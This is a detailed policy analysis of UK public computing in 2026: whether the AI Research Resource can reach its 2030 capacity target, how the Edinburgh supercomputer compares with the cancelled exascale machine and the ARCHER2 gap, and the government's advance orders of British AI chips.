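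For some weeks it was unclear outside government who was responsible for what. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, complained in August that ministers had still not published a detailed statement and asked for answers by 21 August, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*. The Cabinet Office's senior minister and two other secretaries of state wrote to her committee on 8 September. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* reported that Onwurah saw merit in spreading the work across departments but feared "fragmented policy delivery". She also pointed to recently announced funding cuts at the Jodrell Bank observatory, so the Hardware Plan survived while other science funding was being cut.

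Kanishka Narayan provided continuity. He had been answering MPs' questions about compute at DSIT and moved to the Cabinet Office as AI minister, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Within a week he called for continued state investment in chips in an interview with the Financial Times, summarised in The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026). He also wanted visa reform for engineers and faster planning decisions.

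In his first Budget, the new chancellor, John Healey, then put more than £700m into AI safety and British technology companies (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The package included £60m more for the Sovereign AI Fund and new chip design facilities in Edinburgh (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). But well over half the £700m was for security, including £165m for defences against biological threats and £120m for the AI Security Institute. When the government announced the chip contracts in December, it still gave the Hardware Plan's total as over £1.1bn and the machine's budget as £750m, so Healey does not seem to have increased either.

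The Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade issued that announcement together, so the department that sets AI strategy and the one that seems to run the AIRR were cooperating on at least this purchase.

In 2024 the new government took about four weeks to cancel £1.3bn of compute. At that point the Edinburgh machine had a host and a finished building, which the AIRR machine lacked when Burnham took office. No supplier had signed a contract for either machine. A project's progress therefore cannot explain why only the AIRR machine survived.

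The budgets are a better explanation. In August 2024 departments had budgets only until the following March, and the Treasury had added no money for the Edinburgh machine. Burnham inherited capital budgets running to 2030 that probably already included money for the AIRR, so he could keep the plan without finding another £750m. It also helped that his own party had written the plan. Two cases are too few to show which of these mattered more. The plan has survived a change of prime minister but has not yet faced a change of governing party or a Spending Review.

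## Will the AI Research Resource grow twentyfold by 2030?

If the government has only about £1bn to expand the AIRR, reaching the target depends on how much computing power that sum will buy. Going from 21 AI exaflops to the 420 that DSIT promised for 2030 would require the equivalent of nineteen more machines like Isambard-AI.

A capacity of 420 AI exaflops, equal to about 106,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, is modest by commercial standards. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial map last updated in April 2026, draws on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that a single Alibaba site in China has the equivalent of about 133,000 H100s, and that the large American data centres it tracks together have over 4 million. The comparison is only of scale, because British researchers cannot apply for free time on those machines.

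### What Zenith added

In April 2026, Narayan confirmed that the AIRR had gained no chips since its launch. At the time, the unofficial map listed its capacity as 22 AI exaflops, 21 from Isambard-AI and 1 from Dawn.

The first addition was Zenith, a separate machine from Dawn, with chips from AMD instead of Intel. Ministers had described the £36m project as a sixfold upgrade to Dawn.

Neither Cambridge nor the government seems to have published the number of chips, but it is possible to work it out. TOP500 (2026) lists Zenith with 156,672 "cores", a total that includes both the cores of its ordinary processors and the small computing units inside its AI chips. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, each node, or server, has 128 ordinary cores and eight of AMD's MI355X chips. Each of those chips has 256 computing units, so the sum is:

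128 + (8 × 256) = 2,176 cores per node

156,672 ÷ 2,176 = 72 nodes, or 576 AI chips.

AMD rates the chip at about 10 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, assuming, as Nvidia does, that it can skip zeros. That gives Zenith about 5.8 AI exaflops, roughly six times Dawn's figure, which is probably the source of the "sixfold" claim. The AIRR as a whole grew by only about a quarter. The University of Cambridge calls Zenith the country's "largest AI-for-science platform", although Isambard-AI has nearly four times its AI capacity.

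Some of Zenith's capacity may not count towards the target. The AIRR and the National Compute Resource, which UKRI funds separately, both pay for it. Cambridge designed it for simulation as well as AI, and neither the university nor the government has said how its computing time is divided. If the AIRR gets half, Zenith adds about 3 AI exaflops instead of 6.

Ministers and AMD's chief executive celebrated the launch in June 2026, but users did not get early access until August, a few months after the government's spring target. Cambridge expects most programs written for Nvidia's chips to run unchanged. But according to its guide, one common tool for training a model across several nodes does not yet work there, so users have to start such jobs another way.

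Zenith may also have replaced Dawn in the AIRR. govukdiff's *AI Research Resource* (2026), a record of edits to an official web page, shows that on 25 August the government still offered access through Isambard-AI and Dawn. By 18 November the official page, also titled *AI Research Resource*, listed Isambard-AI and Zenith. Dawn may still be running for other users, but without it the AIRR has about 27 AI exaflops, between 6 and 7 per cent of the target.

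### The cloud contract

The government planned to use rented computers for the next increase, but it has repeatedly postponed the contract. In September 2025 DSIT planned to receive bids by the end of November and start the service on 16 March 2026. In November it was still sending suppliers questionnaires. By December it had moved the start to 18 May, and in February 2026 it moved it again to 23 June.

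DSIT first asked for a cloud provider with a reserved block of capacity and the option of more. By February it instead wanted a single broker, chosen from an existing government list of firms, to hire computers from several cloud providers and connect them to the AIRR's website. Stotles' *AIRR Programme Lead and Design Support* records a £498,300 contract for Red Oak Consulting to help refine the cloud purchase and prepare options for expanding the AIRR further.

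The government does not seem to have announced a winner. On 29 July, five weeks after the last planned start date, DSIT still described the cloud service as forthcoming, though it had opened a small pilot. *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized companies cloud computing worth up to £400,000 each, and gave companies one week in July to apply. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre that works with industry, would set up the projects. The pilot could cost up to £8m, about 3 per cent of the main contract, and one of its stated aims is to help officials improve later services.

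The pilot is generous to the companies chosen. At an assumed price of £2 an hour for an H100, £400,000 would buy 200,000 chip-hours. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists awards of up to 150,000 chip-hours on the AIRR's own machines.

At the same price, the full contract would add little to the AIRR's capacity. Its £214.4m, excluding VAT, would buy about 107 million chip-hours. From June 2026 to March 2029, that is about 4,400 chips running continuously, or 17 AI exaflops. Over the longest term in the February notice, to March 2030, it is about 3,200 chips, or 13 AI exaflops. Some of the money will also go to the broker, data storage and technical support. Newer chips might provide more for the money, but even 30 AI exaflops would be only 7 per cent of the target.

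The contract may also end too soon. It would finish on 31 March 2029 unless the government extended it by a year. Without the extension, the rented computers would no longer be part of the AIRR in 2030. With it, they would leave on 31 March 2030, and the new AIRR machine may not be complete until that month.

### What the new machine would have to supply

Allowing 15 AI exaflops for the cloud, almost all of the remaining increase has to come from the £750m machine:

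420 − 27 (Isambard-AI and Zenith) − 15 (cloud) = 378 AI exaflops.

The government has not said whether the machine will supply anything like this, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade gave no capacity figure when it announced the first chip contracts in December.

The power limits in DSIT's July notice to possible hosts allow a rough check. AMD gives Zenith's chips a maximum power of 1.4 kilowatts. A 30-megawatt site that used all its electricity for these chips could run about 21,000 of them, providing roughly 215 AI exaflops. Cooling, networks and ordinary processors also need power, so the true figure would be lower. To reach 378 exaflops, the site would need chips that do at least 1.75 times as much 8-bit work per watt as Zenith's.

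That is a large improvement for a machine whose last chips the government will probably have to order by 2029. According to the makers' ratings, AMD's chip, released in 2025, does only about a quarter more 8-bit work per watt than Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Chips designed only for inference may do better, and Lumai, one of the three British suppliers, computes with light partly to save energy. DSIT also promised to give credit to hosts that could supply more than the minimum power.

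The machine still has no site. Institutions had until 10 August 2026 to express interest, and DSIT said it might then invite a shortlist to apply. DSIT was still working out how to pay for the data centre. It would accept a host with a credible plan to obtain the required security certificates by December 2028, several months after the first part of the machine is due to open. That makes it easier for hosts to qualify, but users with sensitive work may have to wait until the certificates are in place.

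EconoTimes lists the £9.8m AIRR Foundry at Durham University separately from the £750m machine and gives no capacity for it. At Zenith's cost per exaflop, £9.8m would buy 1 to 2 AI exaflops, so the Foundry would add little towards the target.

Durham has tried to host a large AIRR machine before. *Durham AIRR Update* (Basden, 2024) describes Durham's bid to build a 10-megawatt data centre for up to 8,000 AI chips and links the competition to the £500m expansion that Labour cancelled in August 2024. A site of that size would meet the power requirement for the first part of the new machine, and Durham could be a strong candidate if it still has the plans. But the government has not named Durham as the host, and the Foundry is not evidence that it will.

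### What an AI exaflop costs

The usual figure for Isambard-AI is £225m, but official documents give only combined costs for the AIRR's first machines, and these differ. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, lists Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge as a £250m project, whereas ministers had announced £300m. Basden put Isambard-AI alone at £240m. The government expects to have invested about £350m in the two machines by 2030, which probably includes some running costs. A range of £225m to £240m for Isambard-AI seems reasonable.

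| | Cost | AI exaflops | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £225m to £240m | 21 | £10.7m to £11.4m |
| Zenith | £36m | about 5.8 | about £6.2m |
| Planned expansion | £1bn | 399 | £2.5m |
| New AIRR machine, if it fills the remaining gap | £750m | about 378 | about £2m |

The whole expansion would cost more than £4bn at Isambard-AI's cost per unit of compute, or about £2.5bn at Zenith's. Ministers are therefore relying on chips becoming much better value. Matt Clifford's estimate that each pound would buy eight times as much compute by 2030 implies an improvement of about 50 per cent a year.

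The two British machines suggest slower progress. The government got about 73 per cent more AI exaflops per pound from Zenith than from Isambard-AI. It committed the money for them a little over two years apart, so the improvement was nearly 30 per cent a year. Even this may overstate the trend, because Isambard-AI needed a new data centre, while Zenith was added to an existing computing centre. But Zenith is one small purchase, and a larger order might get a better price.

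An estimate of what the £750m machine will add needs some assumptions about when the government spends the money. Suppose it spends £100m on the data centre, £150m on chips at 2027 prices and £500m on chips at 2029 prices, starting from Zenith's cost in 2026. With Isambard-AI, Zenith and the cloud, the results are:

| Yearly gain in computing power per pound | New AIRR machine | Whole AIRR in 2030 |
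|---|---|---|
| none | about 105 AI exaflops | about 145 |
| 30 per cent, as from Isambard-AI to Zenith | about 210 | about 250 |
| 50 per cent, close to Clifford's assumption | about 310 | about 350 |
| 60 per cent | about 370 | about 410 |

The AIRR would narrowly miss the target even if value for money improved by 60 per cent a year, which is faster than Clifford expected. Between 250 and 350 AI exaflops would still be twelve to seventeen times the 2025 figure and would greatly help researchers who now struggle to get computing time. But the AIRR is more likely than not to fall short of 420 AI exaflops, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, on its present budget.

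The British chips could raise or lower this estimate. If they are far cheaper per calculation than AMD's or Nvidia's, the machine could pass 378. If they fail, the government would have to buy replacements late in the programme.

### How counting could close the gap

The government could also reach 420 by changing how it counts. Because DSIT did not specify a precision for its AI exaflops, it could measure the new machine in 4-bit arithmetic, in which each number can take only 16 values. Nvidia's recent chips are at least twice as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so a machine with 190 AI exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic could be reported as having 380. Isambard-AI's chips have no 4-bit mode, so the 2025 starting point would stay the same and the growth would look larger.

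Some of this gain would be real. Many models still give good answers when developers shorten their numbers to 4 bits, so people running those models would get the extra speed. Training usually needs higher precision for at least some of the work, so researchers training models would gain much less. A twentyfold rise for people running models might be only a tenfold rise for those training them.

The allowance for zeros matters just as much. Without it, Isambard-AI has about 11 AI exaflops instead of 21. If officials applied it to the old machine but not the new one, they would understate the expansion.

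Some of the new chips may also be useful in ways that AI exaflops do not measure. To generate each word of an answer, a chip running a language model has to read a large share of the model's stored numbers from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Designers of inference chips therefore put much of their effort into moving data faster. Such a chip can produce more answers than one with a higher exaflop rating, so an official who considered only the 420 exaflop target might buy the less useful chip.

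Renting makes the total even easier to adjust, because capacity is a rate that the government could raise for a short time. If cloud companies had enough H100s free at £2 an hour each, the government could rent the missing 378 AI exaflops for one month for about £140m, but researchers would get little lasting benefit.

To show whether it has met the target, the government would have to publish each machine's capacity, the precision and any allowance for zeros used to calculate it, the opening date and the share reserved for the AIRR. For the cloud service, it would also have to publish how many chips it had rented and until when. The first good test of the budget is due in early 2028, when the new inference chips should enter service. If value for money improves as fast as Clifford assumed, the £150m for those chips should buy about 37 AI exaflops. If it buys much less, the second part of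 the machine would have to add more capacity in the last two years to meet the target.

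## Does the Edinburgh supercomputer restore what was cancelled?

The new national supercomputer at Edinburgh should also open in early 2028. It is a better test than the AIRR of whether Labour has reversed the August 2024 cuts, because it is going to the university that ministers had chosen for the exascale computer. It does not count towards the AIRR's 420 AI exaflops.

### The old machine and the new one

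The new computer has almost the same purpose as the cancelled exascale machine. UKRI (2025) told suppliers that it would run "cutting-edge modelling, simulation and AI workflows" for research and industry. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, expects most of its speed to come from GPUs, as in the large machines that EuroHPC is installing across Europe (EPCC, 2026). The exascale machine would have relied on similar chips.

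| | Exascale computer, cancelled in 2024 | New machine, funded in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 exaflop, about 50 times ARCHER2 | an exaflop only in the best case |
| Budget | £800m | up to £750m |
| What the budget covers | no known breakdown | building, computer, contingency and five years of operation |
| Opening date | 2026, if ministers had kept to the 2023 review's timetable | early 2028 |
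| Furthest stage reached | talks with suppliers | building under construction, supplier due to be named in early 2027 |

The two budgets are similar in size but may not cover the same things. EPCC's *Next National Supercomputing Service* says the £750m pays for "infrastructure, power, hardware, and operational staff". Neither the Conservatives nor Labour seem to have published a similar list for the £800m. If that sum also included five years of running costs, Labour has cut the budget by £50m, or about 6 per cent before inflation.

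If the £800m was for construction alone, the cut is much larger. The new computer can draw up to 24 megawatts. At an assumed 20p per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power for five years would cost about £210m. That would leave at most £540m for construction, staff and contingency, about a third less than £800m.

In October 2025 UKRI estimated that the computer itself would cost £300m to £330m including VAT, which is less than half of the budget and leaves £420m to £450m for everything else. The National Audit Office expected the new machine to cost about ten times as much as ARCHER2 to build and maintain, partly because it could use up to eight times as much electricity.

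Some of the remaining money is paying for building work. Contractors are enlarging a computer room that EPCC opened in 2020 and raising its power capacity from 6 megawatts to 30. Cooling and electrical equipment take up about 70 per cent of the space. The site was probably not fully ready for the exascale computer in 2024, even though the university had a building for it.

Its electricity supply was ready, however. The university had invested in a 30-megawatt grid connection, which EPCC dates to December 2020, before any minister had promised an exascale computer. Labour's new machine could not start running in 2027 without that connection.

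### How close it will come to an exaflop

In March 2026 the National Audit Office reported that the new machine would be significantly faster than ARCHER2 but would reach exascale only in "the best-case scenario". Ministers had promised only a machine that would have ranked in the top five in mid-2025. The fifth-fastest computer on the June 2025 Top500 list scored 561 petaflops, so a machine with little more than half an exaflop would meet that promise.

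The price gives a rough idea of how fast the computer might be. Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225m to £240m and scored 216 petaflops in the Top500's 64-bit test, which is a little over £1m per petaflop. To reach an exaflop (1,000 petaflops) for £300m to £330m, UKRI would have to pay only about £0.3m per petaflop, which means getting three to four times the performance per pound of Isambard-AI.

Between Isambard-AI and Zenith, the amount of AI computing the government got per pound rose by nearly 30 per cent a year. If 64-bit computing per pound has risen at the same rate, UKRI's budget would buy about 700 petaflops in early 2027. The figure could be higher, because Isambard-AI's cost included a data centre and UKRI's estimate is for the computer alone. But some of the newest AI chips are slower at 64-bit calculations than the ones they replaced, which could lower it. Power is unlikely to be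 the limit, since the American computer Frontier passed an exaflop in 2022 using about 21 megawatts.

A shortfall of that size would matter less to scientists than to ministers. Little changes at exactly one exaflop, although UKRI believed that only an exascale system could answer some scientific questions. A calculation that takes ten days at one exaflop would take about two weeks at 700 petaflops, provided it fits in the machine's memory.

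The loss of detail would be smaller still. Halving the width of the cells in a simulation requires twice as many cells in each of three directions, and usually twice as many time steps, so the work grows about sixteenfold. By the same arithmetic, a scientist with 70 per cent of the speed could finish in the same time by making each cell about 9 per cent wider. In a weather model, one-kilometre cells would become about 1.09 kilometres wide.

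A 700-petaflop machine would be about 36 times as fast as ARCHER2. It would be slower than the exascale computer ministers promised in 2023, but it would do most of the work researchers wanted from that computer.

### How the purchase became exempt from the Procurement Act

UKRI opened discussions with suppliers on 7 October 2025 and invited manufacturers of supercomputers, chips and storage to meet its staff at a conference in St Louis that November. It expected to publish a tender on 4 February 2026, but that date depended on the science department and the Treasury approving the business case. The contract would start in September 2026 and last five years, with a possible extension to 2033. UKRI would own the computer and EPCC would run it.

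No tender appeared in February. When ministers launched the AI Hardware Plan in June, they still described the tender as about to begin. On 30 July, UKRI amended its October notice to state that the contract was exempt under paragraph 25 of Schedule 2 to the Procurement Act 2023 and that UKRI would carry out "no further procurement activity" under the Act (Cabinet Office, 2026).

UKRI appears to have started buying the computer by another route in the same week, so this does not look like another cancellation. EPCC reported that the procurement "was launched at the end of July 2026". Parsons chairs the group overseeing the purchase and expects to name the winner in early 2027. EPCC is taking part in buying a national supercomputer for the first time, and he hopes its involvement will shorten the time between installing the machine and opening it.

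Paragraph 25 lets a public body exempt a contract from some or all of the Act's rules in the interests of national security. UKRI cited "recent government guidance", almost certainly the UK government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), published on 19 June. The government named AI, steel, shipbuilding and energy infrastructure in that guidance as the four sectors critical to national security. It also asked central bodies to review any purchase of AI hardware worth £5m or more, including chips, data centres and cooling equipment. UKRI estimated the Edinburgh computer at £275m before VAT, 55 times that threshold.

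The buyer must decide case by case whether such a purchase is exempt, record its reasons in writing and comply with Britain's trade agreements. It must still treat suppliers from countries covered by those agreements fairly, and it cannot use the exemption to gain an economic advantage for itself.

UKRI did not explain which security interest the Edinburgh computer raised. The government had argued in general terms that Britain cannot guarantee access to the computing power it needs for security without enough control over the hardware. This argument fits a national supercomputer more easily than most purchases. But ministers had presented this one as a service for scientists and industry, and UKRI had spent months preparing an ordinary public tender.

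The exemption gives UKRI more freedom over how it runs the competition and how much it publishes. This could save time, but it also makes the project harder to follow from outside, because the Act's usual notices and deadlines no longer apply. The price is also less certain now, because UKRI told readers to disregard the rest of the October notice, including the estimate of £300m to £330m, and does not seem to have published a replacement.

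By 22 September the contractor, Robertson, had finished the steel frame for the supercomputer's building, which is about the size of a large supermarket. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, signed one of the beams. Parsons said that getting the computer online felt "tantalisingly close", according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026).

The computer is further behind. In October 2025 UKRI expected the contract to start around September 2026. The auditors later expected the machine to be switched on in December 2027, which would have given the supplier about 15 months. If the winner is named in early 2027, the supplier will have less than a year. The opening date is still early 2028, so the project has used up several months that could have absorbed a delay.

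### The gap after ARCHER2

ARCHER2 was due to close before the new machine was ready. The timetable in its user guide (ARCHER2, 2026) set 20 November 2026 as the end of all access. It almost certainly closed then, since EPCC's autumn newsletter lists it as decommissioned that month and neither EPCC nor UKRI seems to have announced an extension.

The National Audit Office put the gap at 13 months, counting from the closure to the day the new computer is switched on. EPCC expects to open the service to users in the first quarter of 2028, which would make their gap 13 to 16 months. If the new machine were 18 months late, as ARCHER2 was, Britain would have no national supercomputer until the second half of 2029.

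In June 2025 the Natural Environment Research Council, which helped pay for ARCHER2, warned users that it could not guarantee them an equivalent after November 2026 and advised them to look elsewhere, including at commercial services (NERC (2025)). The following month DSIT said it expected the new machine in early 2027, which would have meant a gap of only a few months.

UKRI told the auditors that it could limit the effect in two ways. It would pay for a small number of additional computers, due to open in 2026-27, and give priority on them to researchers who would otherwise have used ARCHER2. It has since confirmed six machines, which it calls National Compute Resources. A list in the ARCHER2 user guide, compiled before the closure, shows how far each had got:

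| Machine | Host | Ways to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Cirrus | EPCC, Edinburgh | test, academic and industry |
| Mary Coombes | Hartree Centre | industry only |
| Isambard 3 | Bristol | no general access |
| Baskerville | Birmingham | none |
| Charger | University College London | none |
| Zenith | Cambridge | none |

An academic without an existing award could therefore apply to only one of the six. Researchers whose ARCHER2 awards ran past November were better placed, because UKRI contacted them and moved some of their projects to the new machines. By August, Edinburgh had published instructions for those moving to Cirrus, including advice on the differences in hardware and software (Cirrus' *ARCHER2* (2026)). The Natural Environment Research Council told new applicants who needed a machine like ARCHER2 after it closed to select ARCHER2 on the form and describe their requirements, until UKRI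 confirmed what would replace it (NERC's *Applying to use high performance computing services*).

Moving also takes work. ARCHER2's users had to copy their files elsewhere before it closed, because they would then lose access to its main storage. EPCC offered some space for this but warned them not to expect room for everything.

The six machines may replace many of the hours that ARCHER2 provided, but they probably can't run its largest jobs. ARCHER2 was 94 per cent full in the last three months of 2025, according to a quarterly report (ARCHER2, 2026). Its operators were giving priority to the most demanding calculations, which researchers could not run anywhere else in Britain. A group that needs most of a national supercomputer for a week cannot simply divide the job among several smaller computers in different cities.

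Isambard-AI is much faster than ARCHER2, but many programs written for ARCHER2's ordinary processors will not run on its GPUs without changes. Salmon reports that demand for the AIRR, which includes Isambard-AI, is starting to approach its capacity, particularly as the Sovereign AI programme gives time to start-ups. British scientists can also apply for time on EuroHPC's machines, but they compete with researchers from across Europe.

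Parsons wrote that UKRI had decided "inexplicably" to close ARCHER2 more than a year before its successor would arrive. His centre ran the machine, so he has an interest, but UKRI does not appear to have given a detailed public explanation. Age is a likely reason, since ARCHER2 opened in November 2021 and the auditors found that suppliers become unwilling to support supercomputers after about five years. Keeping it running would also have cost money, though it was 94 per cent full and clearly still useful.

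The cost of the gap is hard to estimate. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (2026) put the machine's benefits at more than £4.2bn over five years, or £8.30 for every £1 of public money, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh Uni supercomputer provides £4.2bn impact* (2026). At that rate, 13 months without the machine would cost the country about £900m.

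That figure is much too high. About £3.7bn of the benefits came from academic research, which also depended on some £400m of research funding. Scientists can still spend their grants, move some of their work to other machines and do some of it later. The study's sponsor, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, also had a stake in the result, since it is another of ARCHER2's funders and commissioned the study to "demonstrate the impact and success" of the machine. The gap will most harm people who cannot wait, such as doctoral students and researchers on short contracts whose projects need very large simulations.

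### How much time the cancellation cost

In April 2024 the Conservative government was sounding out suppliers for the exascale computer. UKRI reached the same stage with the new machine in October 2025 and expects to open it 27 to 30 months after that. On the same schedule, the cancelled computer would have opened roughly between July and October 2026, just before ARCHER2 closed, so scientists could have moved from one machine to the other without a gap.

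That assumes the Conservatives would have found the money, which they had not done when they lost office, and that the machine would have opened at full speed. Under the 2023 review's two-phase plan, Britain might not have had a full exascale computer until 2028 anyway.

Even the 250-petaflop first phase could have done nearly four times as much computing in 18 months as ARCHER2 could in five years. Scientists could not have used all of that capacity immediately, because many of their programs were not ready for GPUs. Parsons called the delay disappointing but said programmers had used the time to adapt many common codes, and that several important ones should run on the new machine from its first day.

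The 2024 decision explains only part of the delay. The National Audit Office found that DSIT and UKRI had been too slow to replace ARCHER2, and Conservative governments were in office for most of the years when reviews recommended a faster machine. Labour is responsible for the roughly 18 months between the two rounds of talks with suppliers, and so for most of the gap that ARCHER2's users now face.

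UKRI could settle much of the argument about speed when it names the supplier in early 2027, by publishing the 64-bit performance the contract guarantees and saying whether it has an option to add hardware later. The exemption may mean it does not have to disclose either. If UKRI publishes neither, the first public test would be a Top500 result, probably in 2028, although the ranking is voluntary and measures only one kind of calculation. Scientists would learn more from timing their own programs on the new machine and on ARCHER2, but EPCC could make that comparison only if it kept timings from ARCHER2 before the closure.

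If the new computer reaches an exaflop, or UKRI has a funded plan to expand it, Labour will have restored the 2023 promise about a year and a half late. If it stops at about 700 petaflops, it will be a good successor to ARCHER2 and give scientists most of what they would have gained from the cancelled machine, but Britain will still lack the exascale computer that the 2023 review recommended it have by 2026.

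## Does buying British chips change what public compute is for?

UKRI is buying the Edinburgh supercomputer mainly for the scientists who will use it. Ministers also want the new AIRR machine to help the companies that supply its chips. The two aims can conflict, because the company that most needs a first customer may not make the chip researchers would choose.

### From "a portion" to more than half

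Ministers already had this idea in July 2025, when DSIT's Compute Roadmap promised to reserve "a portion" of the AIRR's capacity for emerging technologies, including new kinds of chip and software. DSIT did not say how large the portion would be, or that the chips had to be British. But elsewhere in the roadmap it said it wanted to "pull through" British designs from the laboratory to public supercomputers, where engineers could test them on real work, and then to the much larger private data centres in the AI Growth Zones. It hoped a whole Growth Zone would one day run on British-designed technology.

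DSIT also expected ordinary purchasing rules to get in the way. Buyers often compare computers using tests designed for established products, and an unusual chip can do badly on them even if it is very good at one job. UKRI was therefore to build a library of tests based on real research programs, with advice from researchers and chip companies.

The government first put a sum on the idea in November 2025. In a letter that UK Parliament (2025) published, it offered up to £100m for AI chips for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence and only once a company's product reached a performance benchmark. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th November 2025* (2025) records the statement to MPs, in which ministers said the offer was for promising start-ups that "currently struggle to get off the ground without investment". Liz Kendall conceded that £100m "sounds small", according to Smyth and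 Heikkilä (2025), in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. (A different £100m scheme, run by Sovereign AI, buys new AI products from start-ups and has nothing to do with chips for the AIRR.)

That £100m was about a tenth of the money promised to expand the AIRR. In June 2026 the UK government raised the sum for specialised chips to £400m, or 53 per cent of the new machine's budget.

The way the state buys chips has also changed. In June 2026 an MP asked when the chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn had been bought. Narayan replied that DSIT did not hold the dates centrally because its "delivery partners", presumably the universities, had bought the hardware as part of complete systems. For the new machine, DSIT is buying the first inference chips itself, before choosing a host. In its July notice, it asked possible hosts how they would install, test and run whatever it bought. The machine's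 future operators therefore have less say over what goes into it.

### How an advance market commitment works

A new chip company has a circular problem. Customers want to see a chip working in a large system before they buy it, but the company can't easily pay for a large system until it has customers. An advance market commitment is meant to break the circle. Economists developed the idea for vaccines, and Smyth and Heikkilä report that Kendall modelled her scheme on the government's purchases of COVID vaccines. It has six steps:

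1. The buyer writes a specification. For an inference chip, this might set how many words a second it must produce from a particular AI model, how accurate the answers must be and how much electricity it may use.
2. The buyer makes a binding offer to pay for products that meet the specification. Investors would put little value on a promise that a minister could withdraw.
3. The buyer awards contracts to suppliers.
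4. The suppliers finish their designs, have a factory make the chips and deliver working systems.
5. The buyer tests the systems against the specification.
6. The buyer pays for those that pass.

In a pure advance market commitment, any company whose product meets the required standard can claim the money, so the buyer doesn't have to guess who will succeed. The British scheme is closer to an ordinary advance order, because the government chose three companies, at least one of which was still developing its chips a few months earlier. This gives the chosen companies more certainty, but it depends more on officials choosing well.

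Vaccines also have the advantage that an independent medicines regulator decides whether they work. For chips, the government has to write the test and judge the results itself, and it will be under some pressure to pass hardware that ministers have already praised.

The government does not appear to have published the contracts, the performance they require or the share of the money that each company will get, so outsiders can't tell who would lose money if a chip were late or slow. If the government pays only after a successful test, the company and its investors bear the cost of failure. But chip companies have to pay factories long before they have anything to deliver, so the contracts may allow payments in stages. The government could then lose whatever it had already paid, unless the contracts let it recover the money.

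A chip that passed could still be costly if it arrived late. If AI computing per pound keeps improving by nearly 30 per cent a year, a year's delay would cut the value of £49m of hardware, the average of the three contracts, to about £38m. A good contract would reduce the price for each month of delay, but it could not compensate a doctoral student whose project needed the machine in 2028.

### The contracts of December 2026

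The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the contracts on 6 December, months later than planned. They commit £146.8m of the available £150m to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. Daws (2026), in *UK backs three AI chip firms with major contracts*, described the state as buying the hardware before its makers roll it out more widely. The first part of the machine is still due to open in early 2028, which leaves the suppliers 13 to 15 months, about four months less than if the contracts had been awarded in August.

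The three winners were unsurprising. The government had listed them first among leading British AI hardware companies in the Hardware Plan, and in June Andy Hazell had called the commitment an opportunity for Fractile and OLIX in an article for the University of Bristol. Few British companies design chips of this kind, so these earlier mentions are weak evidence of favouritism, but they give unsuccessful bidders a reason to want the selection criteria published.

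Fractile, the best funded of the three, works in London and Bristol and designs chips, software and complete systems for running the most advanced AI models. The Cabinet Office announced in November that Fractile had raised over £500m, six months after raising £165m (*Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Fractile is also reportedly in talks with Anthropic (The Next Web, *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*).

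OLIX, also in London and Bristol, is two years old. According to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, it is developing a family of chips that each handle one part of the work of running a model. A language model first processes a user's whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which depends more on how fast the chip can read from memory. A chip designed for one of these jobs can leave out circuits that only the other needs.

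Lumai began at Oxford University and computes with light. The brightness of a beam can represent a number. Passing the beam through a partly transparent filter multiplies the number, and combining several beams on one detector adds the results. AI models mostly multiply and add, and light can do many of these calculations at once using little energy. But brightness is hard to control exactly, and the machine must keep converting results back into electrical signals, which uses some of the energy saved. Optical computing therefore suits inference, where small errors often do no harm, better than simulation. Lumai will supply complete servers, called Iris. Tech.eu's *UK backs quantum computing with £140 million in push to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) presented the order as bringing optical computing into national AI infrastructure.

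The state is already a shareholder in two of its three suppliers:

| | Latest funding round with state money | Valuation | State's shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractile | over £500m, November 2026 | over £5bn | Sovereign AI Fund and British Business Bank; sizes not published |
| OLIX | at least 100 million (currency not stated), July 2026 | over $1bn | Sovereign AI Fund; size not published |
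| Lumai | none announced | not published | none announced |

Computer Weekly reported that the fund typically invests between £1m and £10m. If it kept to that range, it owns at most about 0.2 per cent of Fractile and 1.4 per cent of OLIX. The British Business Bank also owns part of Fractile. With stakes this small, the government would gain little from using a contract to raise the value of its shares.

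The testing raises a more serious conflict of interest. The fund announced its investment in Fractile less than four weeks before the department announced the contract, and ministers celebrated both. Officials may now find it awkward to reject Fractile's chips. The government does not seem to have explained how it kept the two decisions separate, though Lumai's success suggests that a company did not need state investment to win.

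### What an early customer can achieve

The government's main argument for the purchase is that using chips in real systems shows whether their designs work. A national supercomputer can give a start-up results that other customers can check, and those results may be worth more to the start-up than the money from the sale.

This argument is stronger for some of the companies than for others. Ministers designed the commitment for start-ups that struggled to raise investment, but in 2026 Fractile raised at least £665m, more than four times the value of the three contracts combined. It would probably have developed its chips without the government's order. Ministers could answer that the prospect of a public contract helped attract investors, since the government announced the commitment before both of Fractile's funding rounds. Lumai probably needs the order more, because data centre operators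 have little experience of optical computing and will want to see it work.

Buying from more suppliers could also make the AIRR less dependent on a few companies. Its first three machines use chips from Nvidia, Intel and AMD, all American companies. If researchers' programs could run on several kinds of chip, the government could buy elsewhere when one supplier raised its prices or ran short. But a British inference chip is no alternative when researchers need to train a model. Foreign factories will make many of the British designs, so a shortage of manufacturing capacity could affect these chips too.

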